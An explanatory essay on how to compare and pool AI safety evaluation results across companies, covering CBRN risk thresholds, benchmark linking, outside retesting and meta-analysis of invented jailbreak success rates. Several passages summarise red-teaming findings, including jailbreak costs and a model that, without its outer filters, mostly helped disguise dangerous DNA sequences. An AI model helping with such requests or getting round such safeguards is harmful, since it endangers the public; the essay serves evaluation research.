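Companies often summarise their biological and chemical tests as a risk level, which looks easier to compare than a percentage. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects the definitions of these levels in force in December 2025.

| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
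| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model does the work itself | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a regulated or new biological threat without human help | Not in the definition |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a CBRN weapon and deploy it | Not in the definition |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | State programmes with moderate resources | Develop CBRN weapons much more effectively, for example with new designs | Not in the definition |
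| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |

OpenAI was still using the names High and Critical in November 2026. Anthropic had moved by September to the thresholds CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. A dataset that kept only the digits might show Anthropic's models falling from level 3 to level 1 only because the company had renamed its levels.

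OpenAI's High, Anthropic's CBRN-3 and Google's level 1 can't quite be treated as one step, "helps amateurs with known weapons", because their definitions differ. OpenAI and Anthropic describe the attacker's skill, while Google describes the attacker's resources. An experienced biologist working alone with little money has few resources but is not a novice, so a model that helped only such people might reach Google's threshold without reaching OpenAI's. The weapons covered also matter, since a model that helped amateurs obtain radioactive material for a weapon could reach CBRN-3 but not a threshold that covers only biology and chemistry.

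OpenAI's and Anthropic's upper levels, Critical and CBRN-4, can't be ranked against each other, because a model could reach either one without reaching the other. A model that can operate laboratory equipment and make a known, regulated virus without human help meets OpenAI's definition of Critical, but it could fall short of CBRN-4 because a state programme with its own expert teams might gain little from it. A model that greatly speeds up a state's production of a known chemical weapon, but can't invent a new one or work alone, reaches CBRN-4 but not Critical.

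The same risk label can also refer to different capabilities at different companies. Microsoft rates a model "Critical" if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known CBRN weapon, while OpenAI uses "High" for a model that helps novices with known biological or chemical threats.

Risk levels are therefore ordered categories, and the order holds only within one version of one company's framework. If researchers average or subtract them, the result depends on the numbers they assigned to the labels. It is safer to store each label with its framework version and code the parts of the verdict separately: whom the model could help, with what kind of weapon, and compared with what baseline. Researchers can then count the companies that have concluded that one of their models could help novices with known biological weapons.

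The dataset also needs a column for how certain the company was about its classification. OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" the GPT-5.6 models as High in biology, which a company can do as a precaution. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI said it had determined that the GPT-6.2 models met the threshold.

### Matching the conditions

The simplest way to avoid mismatched scores is to compare only scores from the same setup. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, does this for two OpenAI models on one version of FrontierCyber, the company's test of hacking real software and hardware. It reports that success rates rose between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra from 14% to 63% on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium ones and from 17% to 39% on Hard ones. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. Because the benchmark was the same, a change in the questions can't explain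 the gains.

Developers' own tables are often the best source of comparable scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card reports scores for seven models on the same refusal tests. The share of answers to requests for gore that stayed within policy fell from 0.800 for GPT-5.5 to 0.708 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers who assembled these scores from older cards, which OpenAI warns against, could not have been sure that the fall reflected a change in the models rather than in the tests.

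Matching results on their reported conditions assumes that any unreported conditions were also the same, and it leaves fewer results to compare. Testers can check their setup by reproducing a number the developer has published. CAISI did this for GLM-5.2 on two benchmarks before drawing conclusions from the other benchmarks.

People also disagree about what should be equal when models are compared. Some think every model should get the same prompt, tools and budget, while others think each should get whatever brings out its best performance, since a determined user would look for it. OpenAI's adapter for ARC-AGI-3 is unfair on the first view but reasonable on the second. The second view is more useful for dangerous capabilities, because a weak result from a poor setup gives false reassurance. But it requires testers to put similar effort into each model, and effort is much harder to document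 than a token limit.

### Using people as the yardstick

If two companies use different tests, researchers can express each model's score relative to human experts' score on the test that model took. This works only if the experts and the model took the same version of the test, and if the two groups of experts were about equally skilled.

Mixing scores from different versions of VCT can make o3 look almost as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released nineteen months later. SecureBio gives an expert baseline of 21.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% is about 2.8 times that baseline, and o3's 44% on the harder format is about 2.0 times. Dividing o3's 59% on the easier format by the same baseline gives 2.7.

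Ratios are also misleading near the top of a scale because the maximum score limits them. On a test where experts score 60%, no model can score more than about 1.7 times the baseline. Researchers can use a human baseline to tell whether a model is above or below expert level, but "twice as good as an expert" does not mean the same thing on every test.

### Linking tests through shared models

Test theorists have a way of comparing students who sat different exams, as long as some students sat both. It treats each model as having an ability and each task as having a difficulty. The chance that the model succeeds is

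P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty))).

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The number *a* determines how sharply that chance rises as ability increases. Difficulty comes from the results rather than the test-writer's label, which can mislead. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol solved a slightly larger share of Irregular's Hard challenges than of its Easy ones.

CAISI uses this model with *a* fixed at 1. The odds of success, P/(1 − P), are then exp(ability − difficulty). When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds is

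exp(ability of A − ability of B),

and the task's difficulty has cancelled out. CAISI publishes ability in points, with 400 points corresponding to a tenfold increase in the odds. A model with an even chance on a task would succeed about 91% of the time with 400 more points (odds of 10 to 1) and about 99% of the time with 800 more (100 to 1).

In this invented example, two labs use different tests, and an outside model takes both. All tasks within a test are equally difficult.

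| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A's model | 80% | |
| Lab B's model | | 50% |
| Outside model | 50% | 20% |

On test 1, Lab A's model has odds of 4 to 1 and the outside model has even odds, a ratio of four. On test 2, Lab B's model has even odds and the outside model has odds of 1 to 4, also a ratio of four. Both labs' models are therefore about 241 points (400 × log₁₀ 4) above the outside model and equal to each other, although Lab A's scored 80% and Lab B's scored 50%.

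Without the outside model, the comparison is impossible. If we add 1,000 points to both the ability of Lab B's model and the difficulty of test 2, the difference between them stays the same, and so does every predicted score. The data therefore fit equally well whether Lab B's model is far ahead of Lab A's or far behind it. More questions would not help, because the same adjustment works for any number of them. The comparison requires a test that both models took, or a chain of other models and tests that connects them.

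A comparison that relies on a single connection is imprecise. If each percentage in the table came from 100 questions, the estimated tie between the two labs would have a margin of error of about 150 points either way. Each further link in a chain adds more error.

#### When linking goes wrong

Linking can handle some differences in test conditions. For example, it can treat a test with tools as a separate, easier test, provided the tools help every model equally on the point scale. An adapter that works only with OpenAI's models breaks this assumption.

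Scores can also stop being comparable when labs allow different numbers of attempts. On SRE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks at the first attempt and 68.7% within four. Astra's lead hardly changes in percentage points, from 32.1 with one attempt to 30.5 with four. But if we treat the tasks as equally difficult and convert the same scores to a scale like CAISI's, the lead grows from about 305 points to about 701. Researchers who linked one lab's single-attempt scores to another's four-attempt scores would therefore get different results depending on which model they used as the link.

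CAISI fitted its scale of overall ability to results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks, and estimated hacking ability separately. GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, but its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. CAISI also used the method to estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's missing score on a hacking benchmark from a subset of the questions. It marks that score as an estimate, and a dataset should mark it the same way.

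Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same formula but lets *a* differ between benchmarks, because some separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. This can fit the data better, but the same gap in ability then corresponds to a different ratio of odds on each benchmark. The index therefore has no equivalent of CAISI's rule about 400 points. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card has a section on an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index", which Mowshowitz lists in his review. Researchers should keep its scores separate from Epoch's until they have checked that both use the same benchmarks and the same fit.

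### Replacing a saturated test

Linking also helps when models score at or near the maximum on a test. A perfect score sets no upper limit on ability. GPT-5.5 got 100% on a 30-problem mathematics benchmark in CAISI's tests, and a logistic model fitted to that result alone would put its ability at infinity. Scores slightly below the maximum are almost as uninformative. On a 200-question test, one more correct answer raises a score from 99% to 99.5%, which adds about 120 points to the ability estimate.

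Test-makers respond with harder questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the original Humanity's Last Exam as "legacy" evaluations, and the company's current index contains newer tests. If researchers average the scores on whatever tests are current, the average can fall when harder tests replace older ones, even though no model has changed. To avoid this, they have to rerun the older models on the new tests or link the two sets of tests.

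Linking two benchmarks requires some models with scores on both. CAISI keeps results from benchmarks it no longer reports, such as Cybench and MMLU-Pro, in its calculations. Old models have scores on the old tests, new models have scores on the new ones, and models with scores on both establish how difficult one set is relative to the other. If developers drop an old test before anyone has run its replacement on the same models, no models will have scores on both, and it may be too late to run the missing tests once the older models have been withdrawn.

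When SecureBio updated VCT, it created an overlap by testing two models on both the original and the new version, VCT-v2. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both, and GPT-6 Astra scored about three points lower on both, so the versions are about equally difficult for these two models. But SecureBio designed VCT-v2 to be harder to pass by using shortcuts, so an older model that relied on shortcuts might score much lower on it. Testing several older models on both versions would give a stronger basis for comparing their scores.

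### Whether safety fits on one scale

A single ability scale makes some sense for programming or mathematics, where models that solve difficult problems usually solve easy ones too. It is less clear that refusing harmful requests works this way.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* applies the logistic model with *a* equal to 1 to the results of 81 AI models on a refusal test with 450 prompts. Some prompts are unsafe, and others only sound dangerous. The researchers hid a fifth of the results and used the fitted model to predict them. Given one correct and one incorrect result, it rated the correct one as more likely to be correct about 90% of the time. Predicting this well doesn't establish that one scale is enough. Some prompts are easy for nearly every AI model and others are difficult for most, so a fitted model could predict well from the prompts' difficulty alone.

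Models that behave in opposite ways can also get the same total score on such a test. If half the prompts are unsafe, a useless model that refuses everything and a dangerous one that answers everything both score 50%. The logistic model with a single scale would assign them the same ability.

A single scale fails when the order of the models changes from one set of prompts to another by more than chance would explain. Large differences in scores between kinds of harm are not enough by themselves. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found an average score of 95.7% for misinformation and 24.3% for privacy and impersonation, but the privacy and impersonation prompts might just be harder for every model.

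Cisco's results are stronger evidence against a single scale. Moving from a single message to a conversation raised the success rate of attacks by 55 points against Gemini 3 Pro and lowered it by 35 points against Amazon's Nova Lite. On a single scale with a common *a*, a change in difficulty has to move every model's rate in the same direction. The rate changed by more than 15 points for eight of the 15 models Cisco tested, rising for some and falling for others, so resistance to single messages and resistance to long conversations look like separate traits.

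GLM-5.2 was similarly uneven, refusing most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that required it to develop a working attack step by step. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that improving one aspect of responsible AI can make another worse, such as when improving safety reduces accuracy or improving privacy reduces fairness.

Refusal is also partly a company decision. OpenAI can change how a model treats gore without changing the model's capabilities, so a lower score may reflect a new policy. Separate scales for refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones and resisting attacks are easier to defend than a single safety scale. Researchers would still have to check each scale for changes in how the models rank.

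### Retesting by outsiders

Outsiders can avoid many of these problems by running the tests themselves. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, November 2024) tested 24 models on the same five safety benchmarks because developers reported such different ones. More recent projects test a wider range of attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 models, and Gray Swan keeps its test questions private. The tracker gives a single attempt a 5.7% chance of breaking the safeguards against chemical misuse in Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and a 1.4% chance in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers can compare these figures more safely than any pair taken from the two companies' own cards.

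*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. Under identical conditions, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Dollar costs can be compared across models and tests without converting units, although they still depend on which attacks the testers know.

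#### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index with 56 models on 1 December 2026 (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index combines the company's versions of four public evaluations with AA-Safety-Adversarial, its own test of whether refusals hold up against common attack techniques. One of the public evaluations, *FORTRESS* (2025), pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one, so that models can't do well by refusing everything.

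The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers, with more weight on the refusals. Models that behave differently can get the same score. If the weights are 70% and 30%, a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests but answers only 55% of harmless ones scores 83, and so does a model that refuses 80% and answers 90%. The first would annoy ordinary users and the second would help more attackers, so a dataset should store both rates as well as the score.

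Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, including any filters the developer applies. It runs open-weight models on its own computers without added filters, because anyone who downloads a model can do the same. The comparison assumes the same attacker but lets the filtering differ, so it is a sensible way to measure how easily someone could misuse each model, but it does not show which developer trained its model better. OpenAI runs the main refusal tests in its model cards without the finished product's filters, so those results can't be compared directly with Artificial Analysis's index.

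The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context. The index therefore doesn't measure how a model behaves in these areas, or whether it deceives its user during a long task.

#### What outsiders can't reach

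Some evidence is available only to developers. OpenAI used real ChatGPT conversations to forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. Outsiders can write difficult prompts, but they don't know how often users send them. They also can't repeat a capability test that the developer ran with safeguards off unless the developer gives them the same version of the model.

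OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before release. SecureBio asked the models to help disguise dangerous genetic sequences from companies that make DNA to order. Every version with the full production safeguards refused all such requests, but an early version with the outer filters switched off refused only 2.1% of them, so almost all of the protection came from the filters. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters. Tests of only the finished product would have shown a 100% refusal rate both before and after the repair.

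## Pooling results that disagree

Even when three labs run comparable jailbreak tests, attacks may succeed five times as often at one lab as at another. A researcher who wants a single figure for the industry could average the three rates. Meta-analysis, a set of methods for combining studies that is widely used in medicine, can produce this average and measure how much the results differ. Scores in model cards often differ so much that their average means little, but the same methods work better on the changes in scores from one model to the next.

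### One shared rate

In an invented example, each of three labs makes 200 attempts to jailbreak its own model, and the attacks succeed 12, 30 and 60 times. A meta-analysis first turns each result into an effect size, a number that measures the same thing in every study. For success rates, a common choice is the log-odds, *y*, which is the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures. Log-odds have no minimum or maximum, so a pooled value always converts back to a rate between 0% and 100%. The sampling variance of each log-odds is

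v = 1/successes + 1/failures.

The standard method weights each result by 1/*v*, so that precise results count for more. The pooled estimate is

M = Σ(y/v) / Σ(1/v).

| | Lab 1 | Lab 2 | Lab 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks out of 200 | 12 (6%) | 30 (15%) | 60 (30%) |
| Log-odds, *y* | −2.75 | −1.73 | −0.85 |
| Variance, *v* | 0.089 | 0.039 | 0.024 |
| Share of weight, common-effect model | 14% | 32% | 53% |
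| Share of weight, random-effects model | 32% | 34% | 34% |

The common-effect model assumes that all the labs are measuring one true rate and that their results differ only by chance. Under this model, *M* is −1.41, which converts to a success rate of 19.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.4% to 23.4%.

Every lab made the same number of attempts, but Lab 3 gets more than half the weight because log-odds are most precise for rates near 50%. If the researcher pooled the plain percentages instead, Lab 1 would get the most weight and the estimate would be 12%. Adding up all the attempts gives 17% (102 of 600). The three methods would nearly agree if the labs shared one rate, so the spread from 12% to 20% is a sign that they don't.

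### Measuring the disagreement

A statistic called Q tests the assumption of a single rate. It adds up the squared distances from the pooled estimate, each divided by its variance:

Q = Σ (y − M)² / v.

If *k* labs differ only by chance, Q averages about *k* − 1, which is 2 for three labs. In the example, Q is 36.3, and chance alone would produce a value that high less than one time in a million. A low Q would be much less informative. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for medical reviewers, warns that the test often misses real differences when there are few studies.

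Q also grows with the number of studies, which makes it hard to compare between meta-analyses. Higgins and Thompson (2002), in *Quantifying heterogeneity in a meta-analysis*, therefore proposed I², the share of the variation between results that comes from real differences and not from sampling error:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q.

In the example, I² is (36.3 − 2) / 36.3, or 94%. I² depends on both how far apart the labs' rates are and how precisely each lab measured its rate, though people often read it as a measure of the first alone. If each lab had made 2,000 attempts and its rate had stayed the same, I² would be 99.4%.

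Tau-squared (τ²) measures the distance itself, as the variance of the labs' true log-odds. DerSimonian and Laird, in *Meta-Analysis in Clinical Trials* (1986), gave a formula for it that needs no specialist software. With w = 1/v,

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw),

or zero if the result is negative. In the example it is 34.3 / 46.5, or 0.74. Its square root, τ, is 0.86, so a lab one standard deviation above the average has odds about 2.4 times as high as the average lab's.

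I² and τ can move in opposite directions. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) pooled a measure of how eight language models behave when they simulate human users. With one prompt format, I² was 63% and τ was 0.033. With another, I² rose to 85% but τ fell to 0.028. The models differed slightly less with the second format, but sampling error explained a smaller share of the variation.

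### An average of different rates

A random-effects model allows the true rate to differ between labs. It treats each lab's true log-odds as a draw from a distribution with an average and a variance of τ², and it weights each result by 1/(*v* + τ²), where *v* is the result's sampling variance. In the example, τ² is much larger than any lab's *v*, so the three labs get nearly equal weights. The pooled estimate falls from 19.7% to 14.8%.

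The confidence interval around that estimate depends on the method. The simplest runs from 6% to 32%, but it treats τ² as known when the researcher has estimated it from three labs. The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method allows for the uncertainty in τ² and gives an interval from 2% to 65%. IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, found that it considerably outperforms the older approach. However, Deeks and colleagues consider the simple interval probably too narrow and the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman interval often too wide when there are only two or three studies, and they advise researchers to compare the two.

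Both intervals describe the average lab. A researcher who wants to know what to expect from a fourth lab needs a prediction interval:

M ± t × √(τ² + SE²),

where *M* is now the random-effects average, SE is its standard error (0.51 here) and *t* comes from the t-distribution. Deeks and colleagues use *k* − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 2 for three labs and makes *t* equal to 4.30. The interval for the fourth lab's true rate then runs from 0.2% to 93%. Some older guidance uses *k* − 2 degrees of freedom, and with *t* at 12.7 the interval covers practically everything from 0% to 100%.

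Most of that width comes from having so few labs. If the researcher knew the average and τ exactly, 95% of labs would fall between about 3% and 48%. In simulations from *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025), 95% prediction intervals typically contained the true value 95% of the time only when there were more than three studies. Deeks and colleagues suggest at least five.

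Adding studies makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce the disagreement between them. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), which compares language models with smaller specialised systems, therefore separates results that hold on its own test sets from results that should hold on new ones. Adding test sets narrows its confidence interval for the average but not its prediction interval, because the prediction interval includes the differences between test sets.

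Published meta-analyses of language models show how wide that gap can be. *Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions* (Dashti, Khosraviani et al., 2026) reviewed 39 studies and pooled scores from models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now long out of date. The average was 63.7%, with a confidence interval from 60.3% to 67.1% and an I² of 91.5%. Individual scores ran from 25% to 100%, and a score on a new dental exam would usually fall outside the confidence interval.

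A single study can also change the pooled result a great deal, so researchers repeat the analysis with each study left out in turn. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found one study whose removal lowered the pooled estimate, but the effect remained statistically non-significant whichever study was left out. The average in the invented jailbreak example is less stable, at 22% without Lab 1 and 10% without Lab 3.

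DerSimonian and Laird pointed out that the variance between trials includes both real differences in a treatment's effect and differences in the trials' biases. With model cards, τ² likewise combines differences between models with differences in attacks, graders, filters and everything else about the tests, so even a precise value would not show how much the models differ in safety.

### Pooling changes within a card

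When medical researchers combine drug trials, they compare treated patients with untreated ones in each trial and pool those comparisons. Much of what is particular to a hospital affects both groups, so it cancels out. They rarely pool the death rates of treated patients alone, because a hospital with sicker patients would have a higher death rate whether or not the drug worked.

A model card allows a similar comparison if the lab tested the new model and its predecessor in the same way. Suppose a lab's attacks and grading rules add an amount *d* to the log-odds of success for every model it tests. Then

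(new model + d) − (old model + d) = new model − old model,

and the result does not depend on *d*. The difference between two log-odds is the logarithm of the odds ratio, the new model's odds divided by the old model's. An odds ratio of 0.5 means that the odds of a successful attack have halved.

The next table adds invented results for each lab's previous model, again with 200 attempts each.

| | Lab 1 | Lab 2 | Lab 3 |
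|---|---|---|---|
| Successes against the old model | 20 (10%) | 58 (29%) | 90 (45%) |
| Successes against the new model | 12 (6%) | 30 (15%) | 60 (30%) |
| Fall in percentage points | 4 | 14 | 15 |
| Odds ratio | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

The three new models have very different success rates, but the odds of success fell by about half at every lab. The pooled odds ratio is 0.50, with a confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.66. Q falls from 36.3 to 0.5, so I² and the estimate of τ² are both zero. Three labs are too few to show that the true changes were equal, but an average halving of the odds is a fair description of all three. The falls in percentage points differ much more, so the choice of scale still matters.

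The dental studies offer a real test of this approach. The table in Dashti and colleagues has nine comparisons in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the same set of at least 100 questions. GPT-4's scores ranged from 62% to 88%, and applying the formulas above to them gives an I² of 94%. For the odds ratios between the two models, I² is only 43%. Eight of the nine ratios are between 1.8 and 2.6, and without the ninth, which is 4.9, I² falls to zero. The exams differed greatly in difficulty, but GPT-4's advantage was fairly steady. (This calculation treats the two models' answers as independent, although the questions were the same.)

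#### When the lab's conditions don't cancel

The comparison fails if the lab changed the test between the two models. The lab might give the new model a stronger filter or more time to reason, so that *d* is no longer the same for both. The comparison also fails if the lab copied the old model's score from an earlier card, so researchers should use only pairs of models that the lab tested together.

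A test at its ceiling can hide a change. If attacks succeed against the old model once in 200 attempts and never against the new one, the new model's log-odds are undefined. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to every count, which gives an odds ratio of 0.33 with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 8.2. That result is compatible with anything from a near-complete fix to a large deterioration. If neither model fails, the pair contributes nothing to a pooled odds ratio. Deeks and colleagues recommend methods that work better with low counts, such as the Peto method, but these can't supply information that the test didn't produce.

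The way a lab chooses its test prompts can favour the new model. Suppose two models each mishandle 10% of all prompts, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the lab builds its test entirely from prompts that the old model mishandled, the old model scores 0% and the new one 90%, although the new model is no better. OpenAI builds some of its test sets in a similar way, so part of the improvement on those tests could come from the selection.

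Researchers also have to decide in advance which older model counts as the predecessor. Mythos 5.1 ranked between Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's audit, so the choice of predecessor determines the direction of the change. The dataset should also record the time between releases, because a lab that releases a model every two months will probably show smaller changes between models than one that waits a year.

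### Explaining the differences with meta-regression

Meta-regression tries to explain why studies disagree. It predicts each study's effect size from a characteristic of the study, *x*, such as the model version or the number of attempts:

y = b₀ + b₁x + u + e.

Here *b*₁ is the change in the effect size for each unit of *x*, *u* is the remaining real difference between studies, and *e* is sampling error.

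Cheverko, Mavrych and colleagues (2026), in *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions*, used this method on biomedical exam questions. The version of OpenAI's model explained about 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the odds of a correct answer were 3.1 times as high for GPT-4 as for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. No other characteristic they tried, such as the source of the questions, independently explained more than 3%. They could estimate the version's effect because many research groups had tested the same few models.

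In a set of model cards, by contrast, each lab may test only its own models with only its own method. Suppose Lab 1 counts an attack as successful only if the answer contains usable detail, while Lab 2 counts any answer that isn't a refusal. The gap of 1.02 between their log-odds could then come entirely from the models or entirely from the methods. Lab 2's model might even be safer but show a higher success rate because Lab 2 counts more answers as successes. More results from the same two labs would not fix this problem, which statisticians call confounding, because each lab would still be testing only its own models with only its own method.

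As with any two setups, the remedy is to test one model in both, for example by grading Lab 2's existing answers with Lab 1's rule.

Confounding can reverse a result. Suppose that at Lab A the attack success rate falls from 4% to 2% when its model reasons at high effort instead of medium. At Lab B it falls from 20% to 10% when the model reasons at maximum effort instead of high. More reasoning helps at both labs. But a researcher who compares only the labs' averages will see 15% at Lab B, where the model reasons more, and 3% at Lab A, and may conclude that reasoning makes models easier to attack. This is why Deeks and colleagues trust differences within studies more than differences between them.

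The usual rule of thumb is that meta-regression needs at least ten studies for each characteristic it examines, such as a test condition. When dozens of test conditions could explain a difference between only three labs, at least one is likely to fit by chance. Researchers can reduce this risk by naming one or two characteristics to examine before they look at the results.

### Many results from one card

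Thirty safety results from one card provide less evidence than one result from each of thirty labs. Results on the same card share a model, a testing team and often software, so they tend to be high or low together. Cheverko and colleagues had 207 scores from only 41 studies, about five per study.

The simplest solution is to choose one result from each card by a rule fixed in advance. A three-level model can instead use every result, separating sampling error, variation between results in the same study, and variation between studies. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025) used such a model on 20 studies of sentiment analysis, in which software classifies the emotional tone of text. Differences between studies accounted for about 71% of the variation in accuracy, and differences within studies for about 29%.

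If safety results behaved the same way, any two results from one card would have a correlation of about 0.71. With *m* results per card and a correlation of *r*, each card contributes the equivalent of

m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent results. Ten results from a card would then be worth about 1.4, and thirty results from three cards would be worth about four. A researcher who treated the thirty as independent would report an interval that was less than half as wide as it should be.

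Repeated attempts cause the same problem within a single test. The 200 attempts in the invented example could be ten tries at each of 20 prompts. If tries at the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 attempts carry about as much information as 36 independent ones. Q then falls from 36.3 to 6.6 and I² from 94% to 70%. The labs still seem to differ, but the evidence is far weaker. Readers can't make this correction if a card gives only the number of attempts.

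More runs and more questions also reduce different kinds of uncertainty. Repeating the same 20 questions measures how much a model's answers vary by chance, but not how the model would handle other questions. If the model always passed or always failed each question, repeating the test would add no information. Question sets are often small: half of those in Cheverko and colleagues' analysis had 31 questions or fewer, and the smallest had five. With 31 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

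When researchers test two models on the same prompts, the comparison is usually more precise, because the difficulty of the prompts affects both models. To make use of that precision, researchers need to know how often both models failed on a prompt and how often only one did, which they can't work out from the two overall success rates.

### Mixing apples and oranges

Critics object that meta-analysis combines unlike things, and the objection applies to some meta-analyses of language models. *Large language model integrations in cancer decision-making* reports an average accuracy of 76.2% across 19 datasets. One of the studies it covers graded answers on a four-point scale, while another scored correctness, completeness and comprehensiveness from 0 to 1, so it is hard to tell what the average measures.

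Comparing each group with its own control doesn't solve the problem if the studies measure different outcomes. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial of physical laboratory work with 153 people, estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). Pooling the two results with inverse-variance weights gives a ratio of about 2.8, which describes neither kind of work. The difference between them is more informative because it suggests that help with computer tasks may not carry over fully to the laboratory.

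The usual justification for pooling results from different kinds of studies is that the question is broad enough to cover them all. Deeks and colleagues give the example of trials that each test a different drug from the same class. The average of their results describes the class as a whole, even though it may not match the effect of any one drug.

For model cards, the reply that apples and oranges can be pooled to study fruit works better for changes than for levels. A pooled odds ratio can help to answer whether new models resisted jailbreaks better than their predecessors, by each lab's own test. An average success rate across different tests and models is harder to defend, because nobody uses the average model. Its weights are also odd, because they depend on how precise each lab's test was. Someone who cares about the public's exposure would instead weight each model by how much people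 use it. If 80% of use went to Lab 1's model and 10% to each of the others, the average in the invented example would be 9.3%.

Another problem with the random-effects model is that it treats the studies as a sample from a larger population. A few companies build most of the leading models, so three or four of them may make up much of that population. Researchers can instead report an average for the named labs only and make no prediction about others.

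### Combining results without an average

If the results differ too much to pool, or the cards omit the sample sizes, researchers can still combine some of the information. The method depends on what every lab has reported. The table follows *Synthesis without meta-analysis (SWiM) in systematic reviews*, a reporting guideline for medical reviews (Campbell, McKenzie and colleagues, 2020).

| What each card provides | Method | Question it answers |
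|---|---|---|
| Size of the change and its uncertainty | Meta-analysis | How large is the average change? |
| Size of the change only | Median and range | How widely do the changes vary? |
| Direction and exact p-value | Combining p-values | Did at least one lab's model change? |
| Direction only | Sign test | Do changes tend to go one way? |

The guideline has nine items, mainly about explaining choices that reviewers might otherwise leave unstated. Researchers applying it to model cards would say why they grouped certain tests together, what common measure they used, and how they chose among several results from one card. They would also state how certain they are of the findings and what the method can't show. Campbell and colleagues wrote the guideline because many reviewers described their method only as "narrative synthesis", and readers could not see how the conclusions followed from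 the data.

The clearest way to present the results is often a table with one row for each lab and one column for each type of test, with each cell marked better, worse, unchanged or not reported. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, recommend putting the most trustworthy or relevant results first when the aim is to report the evidence. For model cards, these could be the comparisons with the best-documented test conditions.

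The sign test checks whether one direction is more common than chance would explain. Suppose that seven of eight labs report an improvement. If improvement and deterioration were equally likely, the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be

2 × (8 + 1) / 2⁸ = 0.07.

This is suggestive, but it misses the usual threshold of 0.05. With eight labs, only a unanimous result would meet it (p = 0.008), and with five labs even a unanimous result would not (p = 0.06). The test also ignores the size of each change, so seven tiny improvements outweigh one large decline.

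Counting only statistically significant improvements is worse. Suppose at each of eight labs, attacks succeed in 16 of 200 attempts against the old model and 10 of 200 against the new one. No lab's improvement is significant (p is about 0.22), so a researcher who counts significant results would report zero improvements out of eight. But all eight labs improved, which is strong evidence of a real improvement under the sign test. McKenzie and Brennan consider counting by significance unacceptable for this reason.

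They also warn that mixing unlike studies is as much a concern for these methods as for meta-analysis. Researchers who decide the tests have too little in common to combine should therefore avoid writing "most labs improved", since that is a vote count too. Selective reporting can also affect a count of directions. If a ninth lab's model got worse and the lab left the result out of its card, the full count would be seven of nine, and the p-value would rise from 0.07 to 0.18.

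## Company scores and whether they show a trend

Several groups condense what AI companies disclose into a composite score, with one number or grade per company. They have to choose which items to include, how to score and weight each one, and how to combine the results. Each choice can change which company ranks first. If a group changes one of these choices between editions, companies can seem to have changed when they haven't.

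### How weights decide a ranking

Suppose researchers rate two invented companies from 0 to 100 on how fully they document their safety tests and their training data.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | 80 | 40 |
| Training data | 20 | 70 |
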